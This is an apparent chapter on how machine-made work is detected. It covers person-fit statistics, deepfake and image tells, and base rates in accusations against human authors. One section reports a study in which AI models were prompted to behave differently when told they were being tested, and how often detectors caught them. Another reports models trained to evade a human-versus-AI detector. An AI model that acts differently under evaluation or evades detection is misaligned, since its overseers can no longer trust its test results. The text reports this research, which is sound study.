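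A test can also have an acceptable overall false-alarm rate but raise far too many false alarms among people of a particular ability. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* shows in a simulation study that this can happen when the examiner uses the wrong model. An examiner who checked only the overall rate might not notice that the honest students flagged were nearly all weak, or nearly all strong.

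This difficulty is greater for pictures and essays. An exam has separate questions, and the answers of thousands of students show how hard each one is. To calculate l_z for "Ancient Gate", someone would have to divide the picture into parts that can be right or wrong, such as the matching of its columns, and find out how often human painters get each part right and which of those skills go together. The learner essays that Li and Ng scored give some of this information for writing, but only for ten broad traits and one kind of student.

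### When every answer changes together

The statistic compares a person's answers with one another, so it can miss a change that affects them all. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed this with AI models as the test-takers. The paper studied sandbagging, which usually means doing badly on a test on purpose, but which it used to mean behaving differently because of being tested.

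They gave up to 192 language models eight tests of safe behaviour and estimated the difficulty of each question. They used a slightly richer formula than Rasch's, in which each question also has a discrimination *a*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

On HarmBench, refusing a harmful request counts as the right answer. The researchers told some models that they were taking a test and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every question, in others only to the kind of harm where the model was weakest, and in others only when a particular phrase appeared. They calculated l_z from 196 questions and flagged any run at or below −0.87, a cutoff that 10% of the 171 unaltered models also fell below. On a bell curve the 10% cutoff would be −1.28, which would have caught fewer runs.

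| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only on its weakest kind of harm | 90% |
| Only when the phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |
| Never (unaltered models) | 10% |

A flag was therefore good evidence of selective caution, with a likelihood ratio of 9 or more, but weaker evidence of uniform caution, with a ratio of 3.5. The lower ratio depends heavily on one wording of the instruction, which offered the model an incentive. l_z flagged 70% of the uniformly cautious runs with that wording, but only about 20% with the other two. A model that is more cautious on every question produces much the same pattern as one that is more cautious by nature.

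Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and flagged the model if the result had moved too far from an earlier estimate. This caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Using both tests together caught 94–97% of all three kinds of run.

Teachers need the same kind of comparison to judge a uniformly excellent essay from a struggling student. The experiment is limited, though, because the researchers produced the behaviour with simple instructions, and a model that had learned to hide the change might be harder to catch. They also compared models with other models, so "odd" means unusual for an AI system, not for a person.

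### What if the machine gets everything right?

A person can get 10 of 20 questions right in 184,756 ways, some much stranger than others. There are 190 ways to get 18 right, 20 ways to get 19 right, and only one way to get all 20 right. Everyone with a perfect score has the same answer sheet, so no person-fit statistic can separate a chatbot with that score from an excellent student. G is 0 for a perfect score, as it is for Anna's orderly sheet. The usual estimate of ability also fails, because in the Rasch model a perfect score always becomes more likely as ability increases, so the best estimate is infinite.

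A single mistake can still be informative. On the five-question test, someone with four right answers is about 55 times as likely to have missed the hardest question as the easiest. But any good student might make one odd mistake, so it would take several to build a case.

Chatbots reached perfect scores on real exams in 2026. LifePrompt, a Tokyo company, tested the latest ChatGPT on that January's unified university entrance exams in Japan. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026) reports full marks in nine subjects, including mathematics and chemistry, and 97% across 15 subjects. ChatGPT's lowest score was 90%, in Japanese, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. In a later LifePrompt test, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking beat the best human candidate by 50 points on the University of Tokyo's most competitive exam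 and got a perfect score in mathematics. ChatGPT had failed all of that university's exams in 2024, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*.

The Florida State method worked on ChatGPT 3.5 because that model made mistakes in odd places. It could not detect a chatbot from a perfect chemistry exam, unless the student had asked the chatbot for some deliberate mistakes. Harder exams would bring some errors back, but if they were hard enough to make the best chatbots err, most students would get nearly everything wrong. Students who score zero all have the same pattern of wrong answers, so their exams would give the examiner no human profiles to compare with the machine's.

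### Measuring how the answer came about

Two test-takers with identical answers may have reached them differently. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Process Turing Test", which looks at the steps a test-taker takes to reach an answer. It is named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's.

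One study used 30 short tasks, mostly classic psychology experiments, with at most ten rounds each. Ninety-seven people completed them in a web browser. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each went through the same tasks 50 times, using screenshots to see the page and a program to click for them.

One task was a CAPTCHA, the website check in which visitors pick out the squares that contain, say, a bus. People and AI agents did equally well but clicked the squares in different orders. In a memory task, the researchers looked at whether test-takers recalled the first and last digits of a list better than the middle ones. In a gambling task, they looked at whether people stayed with a deck after a win and changed after a loss.

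On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. For each task, the researchers trained a program to tell people from agents. On those 13 tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 using only the scores, barely better than guessing, and 0.88 using the measures of process. On the other 17 tasks, where the scores differed, the average AUC was 0.80 using scores and 0.87 using process.

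These figures are for a single task that takes less than a minute, so combining several tasks would probably separate people from agents better. The sample was three agents and 97 people from one recruitment site. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably has a commercial interest in such tests.

Rmus and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method by training models on human behaviour. They started with Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments. Because Centaur handles only text, they used three tasks they could present in words: the gambling task, a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes, and a task in which people pay to see more information before deciding.

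They also trained ordinary language models of five sizes in two ways. One was to have a model imitate each choice that people had made. The other added a penalty whenever the model's overall habits differed from people's. For each habit, the penalty was proportional to

((model's average − human average) / human standard deviation)²

In the gambling task, for example, one habit was choosing the same deck again. If the model had just chosen deck C and now had a 30% chance of choosing it again, its stickiness in that round was 0.30. Training then pushed the model's average stickiness over ten rounds towards the human average.

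The table shows the share of runs that the detection program classified as human. The program was trained on data from people, the three commercial agents and the untrained versions of the other models, but not on data from Centaur or the newly trained models.

| Model | Habits used in training | Other habits, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agents | 20% or less | – | – |
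| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
| Imitating people's choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Matching people's habits | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Centaur was not trained on a list of habits, so its first two figures are its results on the same two sets of measures. The figures for the other trained models are averages over the five sizes. The largest model trained to match people's habits passed as human in 90.5% of runs, so anyone who knows exactly what a detector measures can train a model to get past it. The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers measured something else, and almost entirely disappeared on a new task. The detector might also have done better if it had learned from examples of the trained models, as a real detector could once its makers had caught a few of them.

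Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually, so that nobody can train for them in advance. A website could use such tasks to check whether a visitor is human, since it can record every click. Someone who receives a finished essay or picture can't see how it was made, unless the maker kept drafts. At most, the work itself contains a few traces of the process, such as the white quills over darker paint in the AI watercolour.

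## How quickly do the signs disappear, and why?

Some signs stopped being useful within about a year of publication. Others have lasted several years, and a few still work in crowded pictures or unedited text. The table gives rough dates for six signs.

| Tell | Sign since | Fading by | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blinking in face-swap videos | June 2018 | June 2019 | No use on new videos |
| No pulse in face-swap videos | about 2020 | 2025 | Unreliable |
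| Wrong number of fingers | before March 2023 | March 2023 | Still turns up in complicated scenes |
| Garbled lettering | November 2023 or earlier | late 2025 | Rarer, but not gone |
| Favourite words such as "delve" | early 2024 | later in 2024 | Some faded, others spread |
| Punctuation and layout of text | 2026 or earlier | not yet | Strong in unedited text |

### Blinks and heartbeats

A face-swap video, or deepfake, puts one person's face on another person's moving head. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) reported in *In Ictu Oculi* that the faces in such videos didn't blink normally. An adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, but the programs learned faces from photographs, hardly any of which showed closed eyes. The researchers estimated that about 7.5% of photographs taken at random moments would catch someone blinking, and people seldom post those.

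Missing blinks were a useful sign only in fairly long clips. If blinks came at random at that rate, about 18% of six-second clips of a real person would contain none, compared with about one in 5,000 half-minute clips. The researchers' program for finding blinks had an AUC of 0.99 for telling open eyes from closed ones, not for telling fake videos from real ones.

On 20 June 2018, the University at Albany announced that three of its researchers had developed a method for detecting deepfakes by their lack of blinking. A year later one of the three, Siwei Lyu, wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest deepfakes had "adapted". According to *What is a deepfake?*, a later explainer, deepfakes that blinked appeared as soon as the research was out.

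Lyu's group had moved on to flaws that he thought forgers couldn't easily fix. The programs of 2019 made a flat picture of a face, then turned, resized or bent it to fit the head. This left blurred borders, and noses that pointed in a slightly different direction from the head. These signs lasted longer than the missing blinks, but in January 2026 Lyu wrote that new models produce stable faces without the flicker, warping and distortion around the eyes and jawline that experts once relied on (University at Buffalo, 2026).

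The heartbeat seemed a safer sign because nobody can see it. Skin changes colour very slightly with each beat, and software can work out a pulse from ordinary video. Around 2020, researchers built detectors on the assumption that swapping a face destroys this signal. But Schneier (2025), in *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race*, drew attention to research that found a good deepfake keeps the pulse of the person whose movements drive the video.

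The researchers filmed volunteers, recorded the heart rates of some of them directly, and then swapped the faces. The pulse they extracted from genuine videos was off by 1.8 beats a minute on average. In fakes made by two methods, it was off by 1.9 and 3.2 beats from the pulse of the person whose face had been replaced.

This sign was probably never as reliable as it seemed. The same researchers found plausible pulses in an older public collection of deepfakes. One of the 2020 detectors also worked better on colour changes far too fast to be a heartbeat, so it may have been picking up noise or some other trace of editing. The researchers now suggest checking how blood flow varies across the face, but Schneier expects AI models to start imitating that too.

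### Fingers, lettering and favourite words

Generated hands improved sharply in March 2023, when Midjourney released version 5 of its image generator. TechSpot quoted the graphic designer Julie Wieland as saying that hands were now correct most of the time, with five fingers instead of seven to ten. But PetaPixel's *Midjourney v5 Creates Photorealistic Images and Even Does Hands Correctly* (2023) pointed out floating hands in a picture of a group of women. Scientific American's *How to Tell If a Photo Is an AI-Generated Fake* judged that spring that the generator had solved the problem "at least in some examples".

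Fingers still exposed fakes long after that. *HandEval* (2025) describes a picture that supposedly showed a child who had survived an earthquake on the Nepal-Tibet border. A key piece of evidence that it was fake was a hand that appeared to have six fingers.

The best recent evidence on hands comes from *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Midjourney, Google's Imagen and FLUX to make 600 pictures of complicated scenes, with several people or things that touch or overlap. Twenty-nine people marked the faults, and the researchers kept the answers of the 23 most reliable. Most viewers found nothing wrong in 136 of the roughly 300 pictures of objects and scenes (about 45%), compared with only 18 of the roughly 300 pictures of people and hands (about 6%).

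These shares would probably be higher for ordinary requests, because the prompts were deliberately hard and the viewers spent about ten hours each searching for faults. The viewers also saw no real photographs for comparison, and they might have found faults in some of those too. But hands remain a weak point in other collections. In *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether AI models can recognise obvious faults in generated pictures, the faults are most often in hands and limbs.

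Garbled lettering faded over about two years. Rowe's *9 Simple Ways to Detect AI Images (With Examples)* listed it alongside missing fingers in November 2023. *GenShield* (2026) describes Nano-Banana-Pro, a Google image model from late 2025, as producing accurate lettering in several languages. This description is not a measurement, but it fits the trouble viewers had with the fake receipts in Tan and colleagues' test.

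Advice has changed more slowly than the pictures. The description of Rowe's page, which he or an editor updated in December 2025, still leads with missing fingers and garbled text. By July 2026, Caddy (2026) had warned in *AI is everywhere* that the old clues were no longer enough, and a Polish article from Spider's Web, *Łatwo rozpoznasz obraz wygenerowany przez AI. Ma sześć kluczowych cech* (2026), had told readers to forget about counting fingers and looking for crooked earrings. Yet in September, Foley (2026) could still set readers a puzzle, *Can you spot all the clues that prove this AI 'photo' isn't real?*, using an AI picture with many more errors than they would notice at first glance.

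In writing, some telltale words have come and gone quickly. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of scientific preprints, including "delve" and "significant", which ChatGPT used unusually often. Use of "delve" fell markedly soon after people began to point it out in early 2024, while use of "significant" kept rising. "Delve" had become a joke, but "significant" is so ordinary in a scientific abstract that few writers would think to delete it. The counts can't show whether writers removed "delve" or ChatGPT stopped using it.

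Punctuation and layout have lasted better as signs. *SurfacePrint* found the newest language models easier to recognise by typography than the oldest. One likely reason is that many readers like bold type and tidy lists, so developers have less reason to remove them than to correct mistakes such as six-fingered hands.

### Four causes

General improvements to a model can remove faults that nobody set out to fix. According to TechSpot, Midjourney's version 5 improved skin, lighting and reflections as well as hands, which suggests that the whole model got better, though the company may also have worked on hands in particular. The heartbeat in deepfakes is a clearer case, because better face-swapping carried over the colour changes caused by a pulse without anyone having to add them.

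Targeted repair of a fault begins when somebody describes it precisely enough to train against it. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for errors in human anatomy. Ordinary preference tuning relies on people's choices between two pictures that differ in many ways, so a choice may have nothing to do with the hands. The researchers instead took a generated picture with correct anatomy and made a second version with an error in one place, such as a malformed hand. Eleven people checked about 25,000 such pairs and kept more than 10,000.

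The researchers then trained two older open models, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, to favour the correct version, with extra weight on the damaged area. They limited how strongly the models should favour it, because pushing further seemed to harm the rest of the picture. The training reduced anatomical errors in both models without lowering overall quality. Missing blinks were probably easier to repair, since a forger only had to add pictures of closed eyes.

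Research on how to spot generated images can also help generators fix the faults it identifies. Hu and colleagues used their viewers' marks to train a program that predicts where people will see faults. They gave its predictions to an image model, which corrected those areas. *GenShield* likewise combines a detector with a tool for correcting what it finds.

People can hide a generator's faults without changing the generator by keeping only its best outputs. In an experiment that Scientific American described in 2023, the team kept only the most realistic generated faces, and Sophie Nightingale, one of the researchers, said that anyone with bad intentions would probably do the same.

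The effect is easy to calculate for the earlier example of a picture with 100 independent details. If the generator gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance of a clean picture is *p*¹⁰⁰. The chance that at least one of ten pictures is clean is

1 − (1 − *p*¹⁰⁰)¹⁰

| Details right | Clean pictures | At least one clean picture in ten | Average tries for a clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|
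| 95% | 0.6% | 6% | 169 |
| 98% | 13% | 76% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 37% | 99% | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 90% | almost 100% | 1.1 |

When a generator's chance of getting each detail right rises from 95% to 99%, someone who makes ten detailed pictures and posts the best one goes from almost always posting a mistake to almost never posting one. A tell can therefore seem to vanish suddenly even though the generator has improved gradually.

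Selection can even turn a mistake into evidence that a human made the picture. Suppose 4% of human pictures contain a comparable error. At 99% reliability, 63% of unselected AI pictures contain one, so an error has a likelihood ratio of about 16 in favor of AI. If everyone posts the best of ten, only about 1% of the AI pictures that people see contain an error, and the ratio falls to about a quarter.

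Mistakes within a picture are often not independent, since a misplaced arm may spoil the hand, the sleeve and the shadow. If 100 details, each 99% reliable, came in 20 groups of five that were always right or wrong together, 82% of pictures would have no errors, compared with 37% if the details were independent. The average number of errors would be the same in both cases.

Mistakes can also recur from one attempt to the next. In the extreme case, 37% of requests would always produce a clean picture and the rest never would, so ten tries would help no more than one. Real generators fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent attempts. Kamali and colleagues found that viewers recognised some pictures from a single prompt as machine-made much more often than others, so trying again does help.

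Curation also removes only the faults that the person choosing can see. Someone who can't read Arabic may post the picture with the best-looking Arabic sign, even if the text is meaningless.

The idea that a machine might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human is older than any of these generators. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing imagines a questioner who tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. In a sample exchange, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Later, Turing considers the objection that a machine's accuracy at arithmetic would give it away, and answers that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

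The wrong sum is off by one hundred, the error a person makes by forgetting to carry a one. A random wrong answer would have been less convincing as a human mistake. To imitate human weakness well, a machine or its user has to know which mistakes people make, and models have been fairly poor at predicting which questions students find hard. Similarly, the models that Rmus and colleagues trained passed as human much more often on the habits their training had targeted.

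Choosing the best of ten pictures hides careless errors but may leave a face smoother and more regular than any in a crowd. Deliberate imperfection mostly hides this second kind of sign. For example, asking for an ordinary face with blemishes can make the face less smooth and regular. According to 2025 slides on the website of California's Fair Political Practices Commission, people can fix odd textures and lighting by changing the prompt or editing the picture, and can hide subtler traces by blurring or compressing it.

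### Shadows, perspective and noise

Signs that people don't notice should last longer than those they do, since raters and users won't select against them. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, uses several such signs. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) describes three checks he applied to a fake picture of four hostages on the floor of a dark cell.

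One check is to examine noise, the faint random variation in a digital picture. A camera's sensor leaves a characteristic pattern, and a generator leaves a different one because it makes pictures by repeatedly removing noise.

Another check is perspective. Lines that are parallel in a real scene, such as the two edges of a straight road, meet at a single vanishing point when extended across the photograph. In the hostage picture, lines that should have met at one point didn't.

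Shadows follow a similar rule. If a picture has a single light source, lines drawn from points on the shadows through the parts of the objects that cast them should all meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame.

Farid writes in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that human vision isn't very sensitive to inconsistent shadows and reflections. Training a preference model on people's choices would therefore do little to make it penalise these errors, and a person picking the best of ten pictures might choose one with impossible shadows.

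Farid expects generators to fail because they don't model the physics and geometry of the world. This is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because real photographs obey the rules of perspective, and a network that imitates them closely enough will usually obey those rules too, whether or not it represents them in any way we would recognise. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2024) qualifies its subtitle's claim that generators don't know projective geometry with the words "for now".

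Researchers are also working on repairs. *ControlVP* (2025) found inconsistent vanishing points in several generators and presented a method that lets users correct them in pictures of buildings, by adding a penalty when edges don't point where they should. The generators it names, including SDXL, were already old by then, so the paper is poor evidence about the best ones. *MagicMirror* (2025), a large collection of labelled faults, has a category for shadows that disagree with the light, which developers can use for training. Kupferschmidt (2026) writes in *Science* that sophisticated fakes increasingly test Farid's physical checks.

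The noise pattern is probably the most fragile of the three checks. Compression can hide it, and *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that fine texture and model-specific traces have become less reliable with GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, two recent image models. Compression doesn't bend straight lines much, so perspective and shadows should survive it better.

The geometric checks also have limits. A portrait against a blurred background may have no long straight lines or clear shadows. Lens distortion can make a genuine photograph fail unless the examiner corrects for it first. Farid's group developed the shadow and reflection checks to detect Photoshop edits, so a failure shows that the picture isn't a single untouched photograph, but not that a machine made it. The checks are of little use on paintings, since painters are free to get perspective wrong.

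### Regularity and long work

Excessive regularity may last because viewers reward it. The training with StyleGAN faces relied on this regularity, and the *GenAI Human Detection Manual v2*, from the research organisation AI Forensics, includes a "stylized smooth glow" and implausible symmetry. Developers who wanted plainer faces would have to give up some of the approval they tune for.

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a generator can make fewer careless errors and still produce pictures that look artificial. Imagen made the most pictures in which viewers found no fault, nearly 70 of about 200. But in half of its pictures, viewers found fault with the whole image, often because it looked computer-generated. Midjourney's pictures looked more realistic, but 72 of them had faults in particular places. So a viewer who checked for only wrong details or only a synthetic look would have missed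 many pictures from one generator or the other.

Long works keep some errors simply because they contain so many details. Even if each detail is 99.9% likely to be right, a report with 10,000 details will contain ten errors on average, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 22,000. Making ten whole reports and choosing the best would hardly help.

A careful author can get around this by working in pieces. If the report has 100 pages with 100 details each, and the author generates each page up to three times and keeps a clean version, the chance of a clean report rises to about 92%. But the author must be able to recognise the errors, and pages that are correct on their own can still contradict each other. Errors in long or specialised work will therefore probably last longest where distant parts have to agree, or where checking takes knowledge the author lacks. Invented references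 are a partial exception, because a program can check whether a source exists, and they persist largely because people don't run the check.

### Are skill profiles becoming more even?

On school exams, the signs are disappearing. By January 2026, ChatGPT's lowest mark on Japan's national entrance exams had reached 90%. Some of this evening out is inevitable, because marks in the strongest subjects cannot rise above 100% while the weaker subjects catch up. Broader measures show more unevenness, and *A Definition of AGI* still described the profile of 2025 systems as jagged.

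Image generators remain very uneven on difficult prompts, as the gap between 45% and 6% in Hu and colleagues' study shows. The study compares subjects at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the gap is closing.

The answer also depends on how one measures the gap in skill. Suppose a generator's error rate falls from 10% to 1% on hands and from 1% to 0.01% on skin. The difference shrinks from 9 percentage points to about 1, so the generator's skill looks more even. But the error rate on hands rises from ten times the rate on skin to a hundred times. The few remaining mistakes would look stranger than before because everything around them would be better.

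As a result, viewers see fewer pictures with a telltale mistake, but each mistake may be stronger evidence that a machine made the picture. It is stronger evidence only if people who make equally polished work rarely make the same mistake, and if those who post the pictures don't notice it first.

### Signs in old works and in new ones

A tell can remain useful for identifying existing works, or it can keep appearing in new ones. A picture generated in 2022 that shows a hand with seven fingers will still have that flaw in 2040 unless somebody repairs it, but the same clue may be almost useless for pictures made next year.

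The difference affects how strongly the absence of a tell suggests a human maker. Suppose that 80% of the generated street scenes of 2022 had garbled shop signs, and that 2% of human pictures have lettering that looks garbled. For a picture known to date from 2022, garbled signs multiply the odds that a machine made it by 40, and readable signs divide them by about 5. If the share of generated scenes with garbled signs has since fallen to 5%, garbled signs in a new picture multiply the odds by only 2.5, and readable ones leave them almost unchanged. Readable signs are therefore still fairly good evidence of a human maker in a picture from 2022, but no longer in a new one.

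To apply this to a work, one has to know when it was made. An archived copy shows that a picture existed by the date it was archived. But a picture that first appears today may come from an old generator, since people can still run open models such as SDXL on their own computers. A seven-fingered hand posted in 2026 is therefore still worth noticing, though it is not evidence of what the best generators can do.

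Old works can lose their tells too, because people can use correction tools like *GenShield*'s on pictures from any year. They can also gain tells, as old forgeries did when the taste of their period became easier to see. How much a later examiner can learn depends partly on whether the generator is still available. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model can make new pictures that show its typical traits decades from now. When a company withdraws a closed model, examiners have only the pictures that people saved and labelled while it was running.

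## When does uneven skill point to the wrong person?

Savoldo was a skilled painter, but the bad anatomy in his lamentation of Christ wrongly convinced a few people in Scott Alexander's art test that a machine had made it. Yet of the fifty pictures, it was the one that participants as a whole felt surest was human work.

Ingres's *Apotheosis of Homer* misled far more people, 60% of those who took the test. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had meant to avoid pictures with text and noticed the text in this one only after choosing it. He links the suspicion to the most prominent letters, "OMHP" on the temple, which spell Homer's name in Greek. He is probably right, because participants otherwise tended to take nineteenth-century pictures for human work. If so, viewers saw a mistake where there was none because they couldn't read Greek.

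Some oddities result from later changes to a picture. The test included a picture of Saint Anthony from about 1435 in which he is tempted by a heap of gold, but somebody has apparently scraped out the gold. Other details make sense only to people who know the subject. Participants were most divided over "Living Saint Hazel", a human-made picture, and some of those who got it right had recognised accurate symbols from the game Warhammer. Anyone who didn't know the game could have taken them for meaningless ornament.

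### Whose work is naturally uneven?

Most people's work is uneven if one compares enough skills. Li and Ng's annotators marked student essays on ten traits, which form 45 pairs. Suppose every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about the middle of the range Li and Ng found, and marks followed bell curves. For two traits chosen in advance, only about 2% of students would score at least two standard deviations higher on the first than on the second, but about 60% would have a gap that large between some two of the ten. So a reader who searches an essay for any mismatch will usually find one, even though a particular mismatch, such as vocabulary much better than grammar, is rare.

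Learners are especially likely to be uneven because they acquire different skills at different times. A student may memorise good phrases long before learning to build an argument. Specialists are learners outside their own field, so an engineer's history of a bridge may explain the steelwork expertly but the politics naively. Greenhalgh, the forger from Bolton, was a skilled carver who made beginner's spelling mistakes in cuneiform.

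People who write in a second language often get help with the prose but not the content. An editor can make a chemist's sentences fluent without noticing that a paragraph is in the wrong place. Writers can also improve their own sentences with time and a dictionary, so their written English may be much better than their spoken English.

Teams produce uneven work because their members have different strengths. A textbook may have one excellent chapter and one poor one because different authors wrote them, and readers don't always know how many people contributed. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes a Guardian report in which the romance novelist Coral Hart says she knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters.

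Some artists make mistakes on purpose. *The uncomfortable tension caused by AI in artistic non-realism*, an article in the American student newspaper TechNews, describes a surrealist who drew broken lines, unnaturally bent limbs and misspelt signs. The pictures, which were about mental illness, were supposed to look right at first and worse the longer one looked. People describe AI pictures in almost exactly the same way. The writer had seen the artist work like this since well before image generators became common.

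### When a person and a machine share the work

A mismatch in skill can be good evidence that a work had more than one maker, but it is weak evidence about whether the second maker was a machine. When a struggling student hands in an essay with elegant sentences and a confused argument, the help could have come from a person or a chatbot. A teacher may still reasonably suspect a chatbot first, because chatbots are cheap and many students use them. That suspicion is based almost entirely on how common chatbot use is, rather than on anything in the essay.

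The profile also doesn't show which part the machine did. In the nurse's report imagined earlier, the chatbot polished the writing and the nurse supplied the knowledge. In a University of Groningen thesis, the student did the competent work and the chatbot introduced the errors. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* reports that a marketing student asked ChatGPT to reorganise a finished bibliography, and that ChatGPT added references that don't exist. A reader who took those references as a sign that a chatbot had written the thesis would have been wrong.

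The horror novel *Shy Girl* shows how hard it can be to tell who used AI on a book. A Chinese summary of a WIRED article, 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), reports that the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one after readers accused the author, Mia Ballard, of using AI. The detection company Pangram estimated that a machine had generated about 78% of the text. Ballard denies writing with AI and says that an editor used it to revise an earlier, self-published edition. If so, readers could have accused the wrong person even if the detector was right about much of the wording. Even AI models that judge ideas and prose separately made most of their mistakes in judging prose on texts that combined human ideas with AI wording.

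### How often is an accusation right?

How often an accusation is wrong depends as much on the share of work that is machine-made as on the accuser's skill. In the 2026 portrait data that Kim and colleagues reanalysed, half of the portraits were AI-generated. People caught 84.7% of those and mistook 14.3% of the real ones for AI.

Suppose people with these rates judge 1,000 portraits, of which 500 are machine-made. They catch about 424 of those and wrongly accuse about 72 of the 500 real ones. Of their roughly 495 accusations, 86% are right.

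Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 portraits are machine-made. The same viewers correctly flag about 85 of them, but they also flag about 129 of the 900 real ones. Only about 40% of the portraits they flag are machine-made. The viewers are no worse at judging portraits than before, but there are many more real ones to misjudge.

In general, if *π* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of accusations that are right is

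*πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to people and to two of the AI models that judged the same portraits.

| Share of portraits that are machine-made | People | claude-fable-5 | gpt-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 81% | 98% |
| 20% | 60% | 52% | 93% |
| 10% | 40% | 33% | 86% |
| 1% | 6% | 4% | 37% |

Claude-fable-5 missed no AI portraits, but its accusations were less reliable than people's because it flagged more real photographs as AI. When most of the work is human, a low false-positive rate matters much more than a perfect hit rate. The last column is uncertain, since gpt-5.6-sol's one mistake in 66 real photographs is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 8%. At that rate, only about 54% of its accusations would be right when one portrait in ten is machine-made.

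An average also hides differences between accusers. People in their sixties were right 66% of the time and were about equally accurate on real and AI portraits. If one portrait in ten were machine-made, fewer than one in five of their accusations would be right.

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the accuser what share of the work is machine-made. The Dutch blog GeenStijl's *Studenten schrijven scriptie met AI* quotes an RTL Nieuws investigation which found that a chatbot had written most of the text in one in five recent university master's theses. At that rate, if a supervisor judged theses as accurately as Kim and colleagues' participants judged portraits, about two in five accused students would be innocent. Supervisors could be more or less accurate than those participants, and few will know their own accuracy.

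Accusers can also count the same evidence twice. If a teacher picks out an essay because its prose and argument don't match, the mismatch has already raised the odds that a machine wrote it, and noticing it again on a second reading doesn't raise them further. Similarly, ten strangers online who all point to the same odd hand in a picture have supplied only one piece of evidence.

### What happened to people who were accused

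Ben Moran, a digital illustrator in Vietnam, posted a fantasy picture to Reddit's main art forum in December 2022. The moderators removed it and banned Moran for breaking the forum's rule against AI art. According to Artnet News (2023), the picture was a commission for a book cover. Moran had spent about a month on it, reworking a colleague's draft in Photoshop. Moran offered to show the layered files, but a moderator answered that the picture looked so obviously AI-made that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and that "you need to find a different style". The moderator then blocked Moran from writing to the moderators for 30 days.

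Nobody seems to have found a mistake in Moran's picture. Generators of the time often produced ethereal women in a Renaissance manner, so the moderators were probably judging by style. Their advice also has a downside. The surrealist in the *TechNews* article gave up much of that style after repeated accusations, and the article's writer removed some computer-aided architectural designs from their portfolio for the same reason. These are one student's reports, but they show how a list of tells can discourage people whose work shares them.

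Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. An AI model flagged 38 reviews that seemed to accuse a book of AI authorship, and 36 of them did. Seven of those 36 gave no evidence. Two reviews accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Those two accusations were certainly mistaken, and nobody knows how many of the others were.

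Some reviewers cited poor grammar and editing as evidence of AI, while the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment treated flawless grammar as a sign of it, so writers can attract suspicion for either. One reviewer of a computer-security guide allowed for other explanations, writing that the book was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". All six accusations in that category were against guides to professional certification exams, which are formulaic because they follow the published exam objectives.

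A book's subject also seems to affect how readers explain its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% blamed AI when the book was in an AI category, compared with 4.4% for history, self-help and gardening. Books about AI may contain more AI text, or their readers may think of AI sooner. Dibia's data can't separate these explanations.

The accusations did no visible harm to sales. Accused books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their categories, compared with 7 for the others. But the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the list.

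An accusation before publication can do far more damage. In November 2026, The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) covered Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent had reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*. Mertens denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item from a writing software company, reports that the agent withdrew the book after a British publisher ran it through Pangram's detector. Foreign deals, including a two-book deal in Germany, were reportedly being undone despite her 11 drafts. It is unclear whether the detector was right, and the dispute didn't begin with a reader noticing uneven skill.

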